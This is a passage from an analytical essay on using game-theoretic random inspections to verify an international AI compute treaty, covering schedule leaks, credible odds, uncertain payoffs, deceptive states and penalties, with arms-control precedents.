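The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention is discouraging. Any member can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 27 years. A government that requests one has to accuse another member openly, may reveal how it got its information, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

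This reluctance reduces deterrence. The 20 percent chance of finding the hidden site could be the product of a 50 percent chance that evidence emerges, an 80 percent chance that some government then asks for an inspection, and a 50 percent chance that the inspectors find the violation. If governments never asked, the chance of finding the site would be zero, however good their intelligence was. If they always asked, it would be 25 percent, still short of the one third needed for deterrence. To reach one third, the inspectors' chance of success would also have to rise from one half to two thirds.

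One remedy would be to give the inspectorate a quota of visits to undeclared sites that it could make without a government's request. It could list buildings with suspicious features, add some ordinary ones, and choose among them by lottery. A visit would then not be an accusation, and no government would have to reveal its sources. The lottery would also put some pressure on a state that had left no evidence, whereas an inspection on request requires someone to suspect cheating first.

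The parties would still have to agree on the number of such visits, and disagreement over that number helped prevent a comprehensive nuclear test ban. By early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered two or three. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and inspections created opportunities for espionage as well as reassurance. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspections.

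A state can also refuse a challenge inspection. In the example, a cheater that admits the inspectors has an even chance of keeping its gain of 5 or incurring the penalty of 10, so it expects to lose 2.5. If it can refuse and keep the site running, it will refuse whenever the penalty for refusal is less than 7.5. With a refusal penalty of 6, its expected gain from building the hidden site rises from 2 to 2.6. The penalty for refusal therefore has to be close to the penalty for the violation itself, and closer still if inspectors are more likely to detect the violation.

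Such a penalty would also fall on governments with legitimate secrets. Barnett expects that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centers, and notes that an honest state must still convince its rivals that it has no large stock of untracked chips. The parties could make consent easier by limiting what inspectors see. Counting the chips in a military data center and measuring its power use reveals much less than reading its programs. A rival would still learn how much computing power the military has, which some governments may be unwilling to reveal.

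## Must the state be able to see the odds and believe them?

Whether random inspections deter a state depends on what the state knows. It may know the announced odds, the odds the inspectorate actually uses, and where the next visit will be. The model works best when the state knows the announced odds and believes the inspectorate uses them. It fails if the state also knows where the next visit will be.

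### If the state knows the next visit

Xu explains that in the standard model, the attacker has to plan before the defender draws the day's schedule. According to *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), if the attacker could see the schedule first, drawing it at random would do no better than the best fixed plan. In the three-site example, it would do worse. Always visiting A holds the state's gain to 6. The best odds hold it to 0.87 if the state knows only the odds, but if the state always learned the destination, it would cheat at B when the inspector went to A and at A otherwise, for an average gain of 8.17.

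Even occasional leaks of the inspection schedule defeat deterrence, because the state can wait for one. With 1.161 visits per period, the state in that example has no reason to cheat if it knows only the odds. But if it learns the schedule in one period out of twenty, it can comply in the other nineteen and cheat in that one, for an expected gain of 7.68.

Routine procedures can cause such leaks. Once inspectors have named a site, the state knows where they will be, and if there is only one team, no other site can be visited until that team leaves. A data center with 10,000 H100s could finish a prohibited run in about 28 hours, so the five days' notice that chemical inspectors give would leave time for four runs in a row at another site. A visa application reveals roughly when a team is coming, and the names on it may rule out some sites. If the only applicant is the colleague from the earlier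 example who lacks the training for site A, the state knows that site A won't be inspected on that trip. Flights and hotel bookings narrow the possibilities further. A determined state could also break into the inspectorate's computers and read the schedule for the whole year.

An inspectorate can close some of these gaps by requesting long-term visas for all its inspectors at once and sending teams qualified to inspect any site. It can also draw the destination as late as possible, so that there is no result to steal before then. New START similarly let inspectors wait until they had landed to name a base. The drawback is that teams have to prepare for trips they may never make.

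Short notice also limits what the state can do with the information. Two hours may be enough to stop a program and delete some files, but not to replace 1,000 missing chips. Advance notice therefore matters least where violations leave lasting traces, such as broken seals.

A leak about a single site can reveal a lot about the others. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. The best strategy covers each of the first two targets with probability two thirds and each of the other two with probability one third, which gives the defender an average payoff of 0. Now suppose the attacker can see whether the first target has a guard before choosing where to attack.

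| Lottery | Defender's average payoff with the leak |
|---|---|
| Guard the first two targets together two thirds of the time, otherwise the last two | −1.33 |
| Same coverage, spread over all six pairs of targets | −0.89 |
| Always guard the first target, and send the other guard to the second, third or fourth with odds of 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9 | −0.33 |

The last lottery does best because the first target always has a guard, so watching it reveals nothing. Resident inspectors could have the same effect at a site where the state would easily notice a visit. They would also already be in the country, so no visa or flight would give away a short-notice visit elsewhere, although the state could still follow their cars. The best lottery is hard to calculate if any site may leak, but Xu and colleagues found a fast method that works when only a few can.

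The compact schedules described earlier are especially vulnerable to this kind of inference. An inspectorate with forty sites can reproduce any coverage with a list of 41 monthly schedules, but a state that recognized the schedule from the first few visits would know which sites would not be inspected for the rest of the month. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) describes a case in which watching one place in the morning is enough to identify unguarded places in the afternoon. It notes that standard algorithms are designed to use few schedules to save computing time. An inspectorate should instead spread its lottery over as many combinations as it can. It also needs to vary its routes, since an attacker who sees where a patrol is can reason about where it will go next. *Adversarial patrolling games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) addresses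 this problem.

### If the state can't see the odds

In the small game from Korzhyk and colleagues described earlier, the first player averages 2.5 by committing to a coin toss but gets 1 if both players move at once. This advantage depends on the second player seeing the commitment. Suppose that happens with probability p, and otherwise the second player expects the first player's usual action and replies to that. The coin toss then earns 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is better than 1 only if p is more than one quarter. Economists have argued about this since 1995, when Kyle Bagwell questioned the value of committing to a fixed action that others observe imperfectly. Later work found that a leader who commits to a lottery keeps its advantage.

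In many security games, the defender doesn't face this dilemma. If the attacker strikes only once and a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover only some of them, the best commitment is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can use the same odds whether or not the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues also show that these odds remain an equilibrium choice if the attacker sees them with some probability between zero and one. If the game has several Nash equilibria, the defender can use its strategy from any of them, because that strategy also forms an equilibrium with the attacker's strategy from any other.

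The inspector loses nothing by choosing these odds, but it may still lose something if the state doesn't see them. In the earlier example with one site and costly visits, the state complies every time only if the inspector can commit.

An example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows why the condition about parts of a set is needed. A single patrol must cover either the first two of four targets or the last two, which are worth so little that nobody would attack them. The defender much prefers an attack on the first target to one on the second, but the attacker will choose the first only if the patrol covers that pair at most half of the time. With commitment, the defender therefore sends half of its patrols to the last pair and gets an average payoff of 9.5. If the attacker can't see the odds, patrolling the last pair doesn't influence the attacker, so the defender always covers the first pair.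 The attacker then hits the second target, and the defender's payoff is −2.

The conflict disappears if a patrol can leave out a target. The defender can then cover the first target two thirds of the time and the second every time, which earns 9.67 and is also a Nash strategy. An agreement could remove the conflict the same way by giving inspectors the right to skip any site on a planned trip.

A state is also a better observer than a terrorist group. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, by An, Brown and colleagues, studies attackers for whom surveillance is expensive. A state needs no surveillance to get a complete record of visits to its own sites, because treaty inspectors identify themselves on arrival. But the record builds up slowly. A small data center in the 215-site example needs coverage of 9.1 percent per period, which leaves a 32 percent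 chance that it receives no visit in twelve periods. If the odds are announced, the state learns at once what it might take years to infer from its own records.

An inspectorate may do better by exploiting a state that has seen only a few visits. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues) models an attacker who watches a fixed number of draws from the defender's random schedule, updates its beliefs and then attacks the target that looks best. In one example, a single guard can protect one of two targets, worth 1 and 0.99. After one observation, the attacker goes to whichever target had no guard, and the defender's best average payoff is −0.497, about the same as against an attacker who knows the odds. After two observations, the attacker has often seen each target guarded once, and then it chooses the more valuable one. The defender can exploit this by guarding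 that target about 61 percent of the time, which raises its payoff to −0.469.

This trick is risky because an attacker who knew the odds would go to the less valuable target, and the defender's payoff would fall to about −0.60. An and colleagues themselves warn that it could backfire seriously if the estimate of the number of observations is slightly off. An inspectorate that expects an agreement to last for years should assume that the state will eventually learn the odds.

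The case for hiding other information depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict. Guo, An and colleagues, in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, imagine a police station with one patrol on half of all days and two on the rest. It protects three districts, two worth 12 to an attacker and one worth 2. If the police reveal both patrols on a two-patrol day, they have to spread the patrols over all three districts, and they lose 1.5 on average. If they hide one, the attacker can't tell how many patrols are out and still goes to one of the valuable districts. The two patrols fully cover both, so the police lose nothing.

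The answer changes if the police also gain 8 from catching an attacker in the third district. On a two-patrol day, they then get 0.5 with openness, because the visible odds steer the attacker to that district, and still get 0 with secrecy. Guo and colleagues conclude that secrecy is better when one side's gain is close to the other's loss. A treaty is usually further from that case, because the inspector and the state both prefer compliance to a violation that inspectors find. This favors publishing the odds and the number of visits, but keeping secret the draws and details such as which chips the inspectors will sample.

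### Ties and safety margins

If an inspectorate announces exactly the odds at the deterrence threshold, the state is indifferent between complying and cheating. A Strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the state then complies, and the inspector's losses depend heavily on that assumption. In the one-site example, with a 50 percent chance of a visit, the inspector loses 0.5 on average if the state complies and 7 if it violates.

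Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call a commitment unstable if the other player has an equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. In *Pure or Unstable*, they prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader's best commitment is either a fixed action, which is stable, or a lottery, which is unstable.

The leader's best lottery makes the follower indifferent between two replies, because otherwise the leader could usually shift the odds a little further in its own favor without changing the follower's reply. The leader itself is indifferent between those replies only by numerical coincidence. Suppose each player chooses between two actions, and the follower gets 1 for matching the leader and 0 otherwise. If the leader chooses by tossing a fair coin, the follower is indifferent. The leader is indifferent only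 if its two possible payoffs from one reply add up to the same total as its two possible payoffs from the other.

Bulinski and colleagues also show that the harm from the bad reply is unlikely to be negligible when the leader's payoffs vary widely. The main exception is a zero-sum game, because replies that are equally good for the follower are then equally good for the leader.

In most games, moving the odds slightly past the tie fixes the problem, as in the two-data-center example. But Bulinski and colleagues caution that a very thin margin is dangerous, because a follower who makes small mistakes may still choose the harmful reply. In the one-site example, the inspector gives up little by widening the margin.

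| Chance of a visit | State's payoff from violating | Inspector's average loss if the state complies | Inspector's average loss if the state violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 7.00 |
| 51% | −0.2 | 0.51 | 6.94 |
| 60% | −2 | 0.60 | 6.40 |

Raising the odds of inspection from 51 to 60 percent lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.09 per period. This is worthwhile if there is more than a 1.4 percent chance that the state would violate at 51 percent but comply at 60. To lower the state's payoff for a violation to −1 at all three sites, the inspector must make 1.345 visits per period, 16 percent more than the threshold.

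Scheduling limits can make the repair impossible. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four targets and one guard, who can cover either the first three together or the fourth. The attacker gains 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively from attacking the targets when they are unguarded, and loses 1, 2, 3 and 8 when they are guarded. The defender gains 100 from stopping an attack on the second target, and much less from stopping one anywhere else.

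| Chance that the guard covers the first three targets | Attacker's best choice | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 50% | Third target | About 0 |
| Exactly 50% | Any of the first three | 50 if the attacker picks the second, otherwise 0 |
| Just above 50% | First target | About 0 |
| Just above 64.3% | Fourth target | About 8.8 |

Under the standard calculation, the defender should use odds of 50 percent and can expect a payoff of 50. No small change to the odds can guarantee that payoff, because the second target is never the attacker's only best choice. The most the defender can guarantee is about 8.8, at quite different odds. If the guard could skip any target on the route, the defender could lower the coverage of the second target alone and attract the attack there. Guo and colleagues proved that, with this freedom, such a change is possible whenever the attacked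 target has some coverage that can be removed. The same freedom lets a defender ignore whether the attacker is watching.

In ten sets of simulated games with 400 to 800 targets, the standard calculation overstated the result the inspectorate could guarantee in 18 to 38 percent of games. In 4 to 14 percent, different inspection odds would have guaranteed a better result. These were random games with few possible schedules, so the percentages are weak evidence about a real inspectorate, but anyone planning fixed multi-site trips should check for the problem. It is less of a concern for an inspectorate with enough visits to deter the state at every site, because that inspectorate doesn't need to get the state to choose a particular site and can break the tie by raising coverage at all of them.

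### What makes the odds believable

The odds of inspection deter a state only if it believes them. In the three-site example, Site A needs 50 percent coverage to deter cheating. If the inspectorate provides this but the state thinks the true figure is 40 percent, the state expects to gain 2 and cheats, which is bad for both sides.

The state's own records of visits offer some protection against bluffing. Suppose the inspectorate promises site A a 50 percent chance of a visit each month but uses 30 percent. The site will average 3.6 visits a year instead of 6. An honest inspectorate would make three or fewer visits in a year only 7 percent of the time, so the state may well become suspicious within a year. Bluffing is harder to detect at a small data center with a promised monthly chance of 9.1 percent, where even an honest inspectorate would make no visits in three years about 3 percent of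 the time. Combined records from many sites are more useful. Two hundred such data centers should receive about 18 visits a month in total, so the state would soon notice a shortfall. But a correct total doesn't show that every site had its promised chance.

The state can't observe everything inspectors do. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, notes that a defender can build a reputation only for behavior that others can observe. In one of his examples, the first player gets 6.5 if the other player can distinguish all four of its actions, 3.5 if the other can tell only which of two pairs the action belongs to, and 2 if the other can't distinguish any of them. A state can count visits, but it can't see how carefully inspectors read its workload records back at headquarters. Inspectors who expect to find nothing have a reason to skimp on that work, and the state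 knows it. The coverage probability may therefore be credible even if the chance of finding a violation during a visit isn't. An agreement could help by fixing the number of chips to sample and requiring publication of how often inspectors find violations that colleagues have planted as a test.

An auditable lottery would let outsiders check every draw without learning the result in advance. Standard cryptography is enough for this.

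1. The inspectorate publishes the odds for each site. It also picks a secret random number and publishes a digital fingerprint of it, which doesn't reveal the number but would expose any later change to it.
2. Shortly before the team leaves, someone outside the inspectorate's control publishes a second random number.
3. A public formula combines the two numbers and selects a site. Only the inspectorate can calculate the result, because only it knows the secret number.
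4. After the visit, the inspectorate reveals the secret number, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

Conitzer analyzes a similar arrangement in theory, in which a trusted mediator privately tells the defender what to do and publishes the instruction afterward, so the defender can build a reputation for following it. The inspectorate would need a new pair of numbers for each trip, so that revealing one draw gave no clue to the next. A spy who stole the secret number would still have to wait for the second one, and would then have only the hours before departure to act.

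The treaty text has to specify the rest. Avenhaus and Okada wrote in 1992 that various international safeguards systems already announced their procedures in advance. In their model, the inspectorate also announces which measurements will raise an alarm. This matters because a suspected government has good reason to press the inspectorate to treat an awkward reading as an error. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) similarly proposes that parties to a US-Chinese agreement on AI decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

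Political pressure can also remove visits that the lottery has selected. If a powerful state got a quarter of the visits to its sites canceled, coverage at site A would fall from 50 to 37.5 percent, and a violation there would be worth 2.5 to the state. If the lottery were auditable, the other members could see that the draw had picked the site and nobody had gone, but that helps only if some of them are willing to object. The rules could also let the inspectorate add visits in response to intelligence but never cancel a selected one. Extra visits don't weaken deterrence as long as they have their own budget.

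The inspected state helps negotiate the odds of inspection. This makes the odds more credible to it, because it knows the formula and could supply the second random number. But a government that wants room to cheat can also use the negotiations to ask for longer notice, a separate visa for each trip or a cap on annual visits, and it can give a respectable justification for each. Running the lottery honestly can't make up for odds that are too low, and the chemical weapons inspectorate's caps and formula show how far negotiated odds can be from what deterrence requires. Negotiators should calculate what each such rule would reveal about the next visit before they accept it.

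Daley suggests that the parties jointly govern the technical body that checks compliance. This would reassure both governments, but it could also put officials of the inspected state inside the organization that holds the schedule. Drawing the schedule late and keeping the secret numbers from that state's nationals would each reduce this risk.

If the two countries inspected each other directly, each would have less reason to doubt that the visits would happen, since both governments would want to catch the other cheating. The inspected state would worry more that its rival was choosing sites to spy on them. An auditable lottery would partly address that concern too, by showing that the site was picked at random.

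## What if the state's gains and penalties are not what the inspector assumes?

A state that believes the inspection odds still decides whether to cheat based on its own gains and penalties, which the inspector can only estimate. In the three-site example, a violation is worth 10 to the state at site A, 6 at B and 4 at C, the penalty is 10 everywhere, and 1.161 visits per period are enough to deter cheating. Suppose the inspector makes exactly that many visits, but a violation at C is really worth 8. The planned coverage of 28.6 percent leaves the state an expected gain of 2.86 at C, so it cheats there. Deterring it would have required coverage of 44.4 percent, or 0.16 more visits per period.

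Overestimating the state's gain does much less harm than underestimating it. An inspector who thinks C is worth 8 to the state when it is worth 4 wastes 0.16 of a visit per period, and the state still complies. Suppose, as in the earlier one-site example, that the inspector loses 1 for a visit, 10 for an undetected violation and 3 for a detected one. The extra coverage at C is then worthwhile whenever there is more than a 2 percent chance that the higher figure is right.

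### Probabilities or ranges

The Bayesian approach described earlier assigns a probability to each possible type of state. Suppose the inspector has only one visit per period, too few to deter the state, and wants to keep the state's average gain as low as possible. If C is worth 4, planning for 8 raises the state's gain from 0.87 to 1.90. If C is worth 8, planning for 4 raises it from 1.90 to 3.98. The inspector should therefore plan for 8 if the probability that C is worth 8 is above about one third, and for 4 otherwise.

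This method needs a probability, but many security agencies lack the data to estimate one (Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe 2014, *Stop the Compartmentalization*). An AI inspectorate would start with no record of violations.

The alternative is to give each payoff a range and prepare for the worst case within it. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* describes a fast algorithm for this. For any schedule, the defender works out the lowest and highest payoff the attacker might expect at each site. The highest of the low figures is a payoff the attacker can count on. The attacker might choose any site whose high figure reaches that level, so the defender picks the schedule with the best worst-case result across those sites. The algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact method took for 300 targets.

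The rule is simpler under a treaty because complying is always worth 0 to the state. A site is safe only if the state's highest plausible expected payoff from cheating there is no more than 0, so the inspector calculates the deterrence threshold with the highest plausible gains and the lowest plausible penalty.

| What the inspector allows for | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Coverage of C | Visits per period |
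|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates only | 50% | 37.5% | 28.6% | 1.16 |
| Gains up to 50 percent higher | 60% | 47.4% | 37.5% | 1.45 |
| Also a penalty as low as 5 | 75% | 64.3% | 54.5% | 1.94 |
| Also coverage that seems up to 10 points lower than planned | 85% | 74.3% | 64.5% | 2.24 |

The last row follows Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe, whose method accounts together for uncertain payoffs, missed patrols and an attacker who misreads the odds. Earlier methods handled these problems separately, so a schedule that was safe against one could fail against another. In this example, guarding against all three nearly doubles the number of visits.

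Ignoring the uncertainty can also produce poor schedules. In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, schedules that treated the average payoff as exact did very poorly in every kind of random game tested. Schedules built for ranges of payoffs did only slightly worse than ordinary ones when the original estimates were right. However, the attacker always attacked in these games, so the tests measured how well schedules limited damage, not how often they deterred attacks.

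### Pricing forbidden AI work

The inspector needs to know only the ratio of the state's gain to its penalty, not the gain in dollars. Deterrence takes 9 percent coverage if the gain is a tenth of the penalty and 91 percent if it is ten times the penalty.

For AI, even this ratio could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The gain from a prohibited training run depends on what the finished model can do, which the state itself may not know until training ends. It also depends on how far behind the state's rivals are and how long they would take to catch up. Daley distinguishes a small lead, which may be temporary and let both sides expect to keep competing, from a lead large enough that it might give its owner a lasting and decisive advantage.

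Even a small chance of a decisive advantage can outweigh everything else in the state's decision. Suppose a violation at site A is normally worth 10 to the state, but has some chance of producing a decisive lead worth 1,000. The penalty is still 10, and a visit always stops the violation in time.

| Chance of a decisive lead | State's average gain if undetected | Coverage needed at A |
|---|---|---|
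| 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 1% | 19.9 | 67% |
| 5% | 59.5 | 86% |
| 20% | 208 | 95% |

A state's decision to cheat depends on its own estimate of the chance that cheating would give it a decisive lead, and inspectors can't observe that estimate. An inspection schedule could deter a state for years and then fail within weeks because the state's researchers reported a promising result. The penalty might disappear at the same time, since a state with a decisive lead may be too powerful to punish.

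Planning for a range of possible gains doesn't solve this problem, because a range that includes 1,000 requires an inspector at the site almost all the time, and a range that leaves it out fails in the case that matters most. A better remedy is to set the limit on training so low that no single violation could produce a decisive lead. If the state needed ten undetected violations at site A, each with a 50 percent chance of a visit, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A gain of 1,000 would then not justify risking a penalty of 10.

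### Teaching the inspector false preferences

An inspector might try to learn a state's preferences from its conduct. For example, repeated disputes over access to one data center could suggest that the state has something to gain there. Researchers have designed algorithms for security games that try a series of schedules, record where the attacker strikes, and infer its payoffs. Most of these algorithms assume that the attacker responds honestly.

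*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can exploit that assumption. In a simple case, one guard protects two targets, A and B, and the defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and 0 from a failed attack. If the attacker is honest about these payoffs, the defender learns to guard A 75 percent of the time. The attacker then attacks A, with an expected gain of 0.75, and the defender's expected loss is 0.25.

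Now suppose the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender learns to split the guard's time evenly. The attacker still goes to A, where its expected gain is now 1.5, and the defender's expected loss doubles to 0.5. The defender cannot detect the lie because the attacker's behavior is consistent with the false payoffs.

In imitative deception, an attacker consistently behaves like one with different payoffs. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that if the attacker can imitate any payoffs, one of its best lies always leads the defender to a maximin strategy, the schedule with the best guaranteed result against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have calculated that schedule without knowing anything about the attacker, so it gains nothing by trying to learn the attacker's payoffs.

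*Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (2019) proves much the same result and gives an example with three targets and one guard. Against an honest attacker, the defender covers each target a third of the time, and the attacker's expected gain is one third. A deceptive attacker can lead the defender to remove all coverage from the third target, then attack that target for a guaranteed gain of 1. The result depends on the structure of security games and does not hold in some other games. The attacker has no reason to lie if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

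Neither model lets the attacker comply, and both assume that it keeps pretending forever. Under a treaty, the obvious state to imitate is one with no interest in cheating. A government that did this forever would be obeying the treaty, so the danger is that it would stop pretending once the inspector had relaxed.

Suppose the inspector lowers coverage at site A by 5 percentage points after every clean year, starting from 50 percent. After one year, a violation is worth 1 to the state, and after three years it is worth 3. A patient state waits because each clean year makes a later violation worth more. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the inspector can safely make fewer visits.

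*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker that can stop pretending partway through a game with a fixed number of rounds. The defender updates its beliefs about the attacker's type after each round, so the attacker may choose a worse target early on to hide its type. In the experiments, defenders who ignored this possibility suffered significant losses, and those who allowed for it avoided most of them. The attacker gains nothing by pretending in the last round, so a treaty with an expiry date needs full coverage until it expires.

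A government can also mislead inspectors into overestimating its gain from cheating. Iraq obstructed inspectors before the 2003 war, although it turned out to have no major weapons program. Saddam Hussein later told FBI interrogators that he had feared looking weak to Iran. An algorithm that learned from Iraq's conduct would have made that mistake.

### Rules that make lying less useful

A defender can reduce what an attacker gains by lying if it decides in advance how it will respond to each pattern of attacker behavior. In the two-target example, it could commit to guarding B slightly less than the learned schedule recommends. An attacker that pretends to value both targets equally would then have to attack B to keep up the pretense. Its expected payoff there would be about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it gets by being honest.

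*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to a ranger who can patrol one of two areas. A poacher loses 1 if caught and ordinarily gains 1 from a successful hunt in either area. Half the time, black market prices change that gain to 3 in area 1 and one third in area 2. A poacher facing the changed prices can raise its expected payoff from 0 to 1 by imitating an ordinary poacher, which lowers the ranger's average payoff from 0.25 to 0.

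The ranger can fix this by responding to ordinary behavior with a patrol of area 1 just over half the time, which sends an ordinary poacher to area 2. An imitator would have to go there too and would lose a third of a point on average, so it does better by being honest. The ranger's average payoff then recovers to 0.2475. Breaking ties against the defender, which the standard model never does, makes the lie unprofitable.

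In general Stackelberg games, finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard, and so is finding a good approximation. Gan, Guo and colleagues found a fast method for security games with a limited list of attacker types. They also proposed a simpler policy, based on quantal response, that randomly chooses which of the attacker's equally good targets to steer it toward. In random games, a defender who ignored deception lost very little unless the attacker could imitate an opponent whose gains exactly matched the defender's losses. When it could, the best policy did much better than naive learning and sometimes recovered nearly everything the defender would have had against an honest attacker.

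*Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) presents an algorithm that does not need to identify the attacker. It combines the DOBSS solver with random changes to its record of past attackers. "No regret" means that over time its average result approaches that of the best fixed schedule in hindsight. This is useful against a varied stream of attackers, but the comparison normally takes their past behavior as given, so it is less reassuring against a single state that behaves well in order to change the schedule.

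An inspectorate could use a simpler rule that sets a minimum coverage for each site based on chip counts, power supply and the highest plausible gain. Suspicious conduct could raise coverage, but good conduct could never lower it below the minimum. A state would then gain nothing by hiding its interest in a site. Honest governments would object that years of compliance earned them no relief. Some relief might be reasonable in exchange for their consent, but the inspectorate should not offer it as lower odds of inspection.

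Inspectors could try deception themselves. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), a leader rewards one of the follower's actions until the follower, who learns from experience, favors it, then changes strategy to exploit that preference. A treaty inspector could similarly neglect a site to tempt the state into a violation. Inspectors have little reason to do this, though, because an agreement succeeds when the state complies.

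### Penalties for a state

An arrest at an airport ends the game, but a state that inspectors catch can still dispute the finding, ask its allies to block sanctions, or leave the treaty. The number of visits needed in the three-site example depends heavily on the penalty the state ultimately expects.

| Penalty | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Coverage of C | Visits per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
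| 50 | 16.7% | 10.7% | 7.4% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 50% | 37.5% | 28.6% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 75% | 66.7% | 2.25 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |

With no penalty, a state caught cheating loses only the gain from that violation, so any chance of escaping detection makes cheating worthwhile. To deter cheating, the inspector would have to visit all three sites in every period.

An official penalty of 10 can easily become an expected penalty of 2. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that other members accept the inspectors' finding, and a 40 percent chance that they then agree on sanctions. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, and the inspectorate needs almost twice as many visits as it would if the penalty were certain to be 10. The right to withdraw also limits the penalty, because a state that can escape sanctions by leaving can lose no more than it would lose by leaving.

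Delaying the penalty has a similar effect. A government that discounts future losses by 20 percent a year treats a penalty of 10 four years away as about 4.1 today. Deterring that government then takes 1.80 visits per period.

### Threats that nobody believes

When the penalty is weak, a defender can need far more inspections. Deutsch and colleagues summarize a 2011 model of nuclear smuggling by Haphuriwat and colleagues, in which a defender inspects some shipping containers and threatens to retaliate for any attempt to smuggle in a bomb. Partial inspection can deter smugglers in theory, but unless retaliation would harm them severely, the defender will probably have to inspect every container.

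That model assumes that the defender always carries out its threats. In *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, Shan and Zhuang (2014) let the defender decide whether to retaliate after a smuggling attempt. It retaliates only if doing so costs less than the reputation it would lose by backing down plus the public approval it would gain by following through. The smuggler can make the same calculation, so it ignores a threat that the defender would not want to carry out.

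For a single bomb, the share of containers that the defender has to inspect is

(1/p) × (1 − (a + k₀) / (v − k₁ + k₀)),

where p is the chance that an inspection finds the bomb, a is the cost of acquiring and smuggling it, v is the damage it would do, which the model counts as the smuggler's gain, and k₁ and k₀ are the smuggler's losses from retaliation after a successful and a failed attempt. Shan and Zhuang use estimates of $3 trillion for v, $2.98 trillion for k₁ and up to $50 billion for k₀. With a smuggling cost of $1 billion and inspections that never miss, the formula gives these results.

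| Retaliation the smuggler believes in | Containers to inspect |
|---|---|
| After success and after failure | 27% |
| Only after success | 95% |
| Only after failure | 98% |
| None | Almost 100% |

If inspections found only half the bombs, the defender would have to inspect 54 percent of containers in the best case, and no amount of inspection would be enough in the other three cases. The dollar figures are very rough. Retaliation after a failed attempt matters so much because it is the only penalty that more inspections make more likely.

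A treaty should therefore set the penalty before anyone breaks the rules. Shan and Zhuang mention tripwires, which commit a defender to retaliate by attaching severe consequences to backing down. An AI agreement could hold a financial deposit from each member, or stop chip exports to a violator automatically unless the other members voted to resume them. A violator's allies would then need a majority to stop the penalty, whereas under many existing arrangements they only need to keep its supporters from getting a majority. But automatic penalties make false findings more harmful, so governments would probably demand stronger evidence before a penalty took effect.

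### What happened after past violations

Governments have often detected violations of arms control agreements without punishing them quickly, or at all.

| State | What came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | In 1992, IAEA measurements contradicted its account of its plutonium | It threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, received fuel oil under a 1994 deal, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
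| Iran | In 2002, an exile group revealed secret nuclear sites | The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006 |
| South Korea | In 2004, it admitted to undeclared uranium enrichment experiments | The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council |
| Russia | In 2014, the United States accused it of testing a missile banned by a 1987 treaty | Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 |
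| Syria | In 2016, a joint UN and OPCW investigation found that its forces had used chlorine as a weapon | Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions in February 2017 |

These cases are a biased sample, because the table omits governments that complied for fear of the penalty. Penalties on states can also be severe. Sanctions eventually cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half. But they began more than four years after the disclosure, and a state could finish a prohibited AI project in far less time.

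Punishing a violator would be harder still under an agreement between the United States and China. Each can veto sanctions in the Security Council, and each is too large a trading partner for most countries to isolate. The most believable penalty is for the other side to resume its own prohibited work. It would want to do so anyway, so the threat needs no vote or automatic trigger. But a violator far enough ahead may not mind the race starting again.

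### Detection as early warning

Finding a violation can be valuable even if nobody punishes it, because other states can respond before the violator gets the full benefit. They might restart their own research, strengthen their cyber defenses or cut off supplies. Inspections then limit the harm from cheating even when they fail to deter it, much as airport patrols do with attacks.

Suppose the penalty is zero, and an undetected violation harms other states by 10 at site A, 6 at B and 4 at C. If a warning lets those states prevent all the harm, an inspector with one visit per period does best by visiting A with a probability of 61 percent, B with 35 percent and C with 3 percent. The expected harm is then 3.87 wherever the state cheats, compared with up to 10 without inspections. If a warning prevents only half the harm, the best schedule still lowers the maximum expected harm to 5.63.

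This schedule is a maximin strategy, and it depends only on what the other states stand to lose. Those states know their own losses better than they know the cheater's gains, and the cheater can't distort the schedule by pretending to have different preferences. An inspectorate that doubts it can deter a state at all could therefore switch to this schedule without learning anything more about that state.

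Daley proposes building an agreement around such warnings. Daley's test case is a US-Chinese agreement under which each side must declare in advance any training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it. Both could keep developing AI, so each would give up less than under a cap. Daley calls this agreement weaker than a limit on capabilities but still useful, because it makes surprises less damaging. Each side would still have to reveal information that its rival could exploit.

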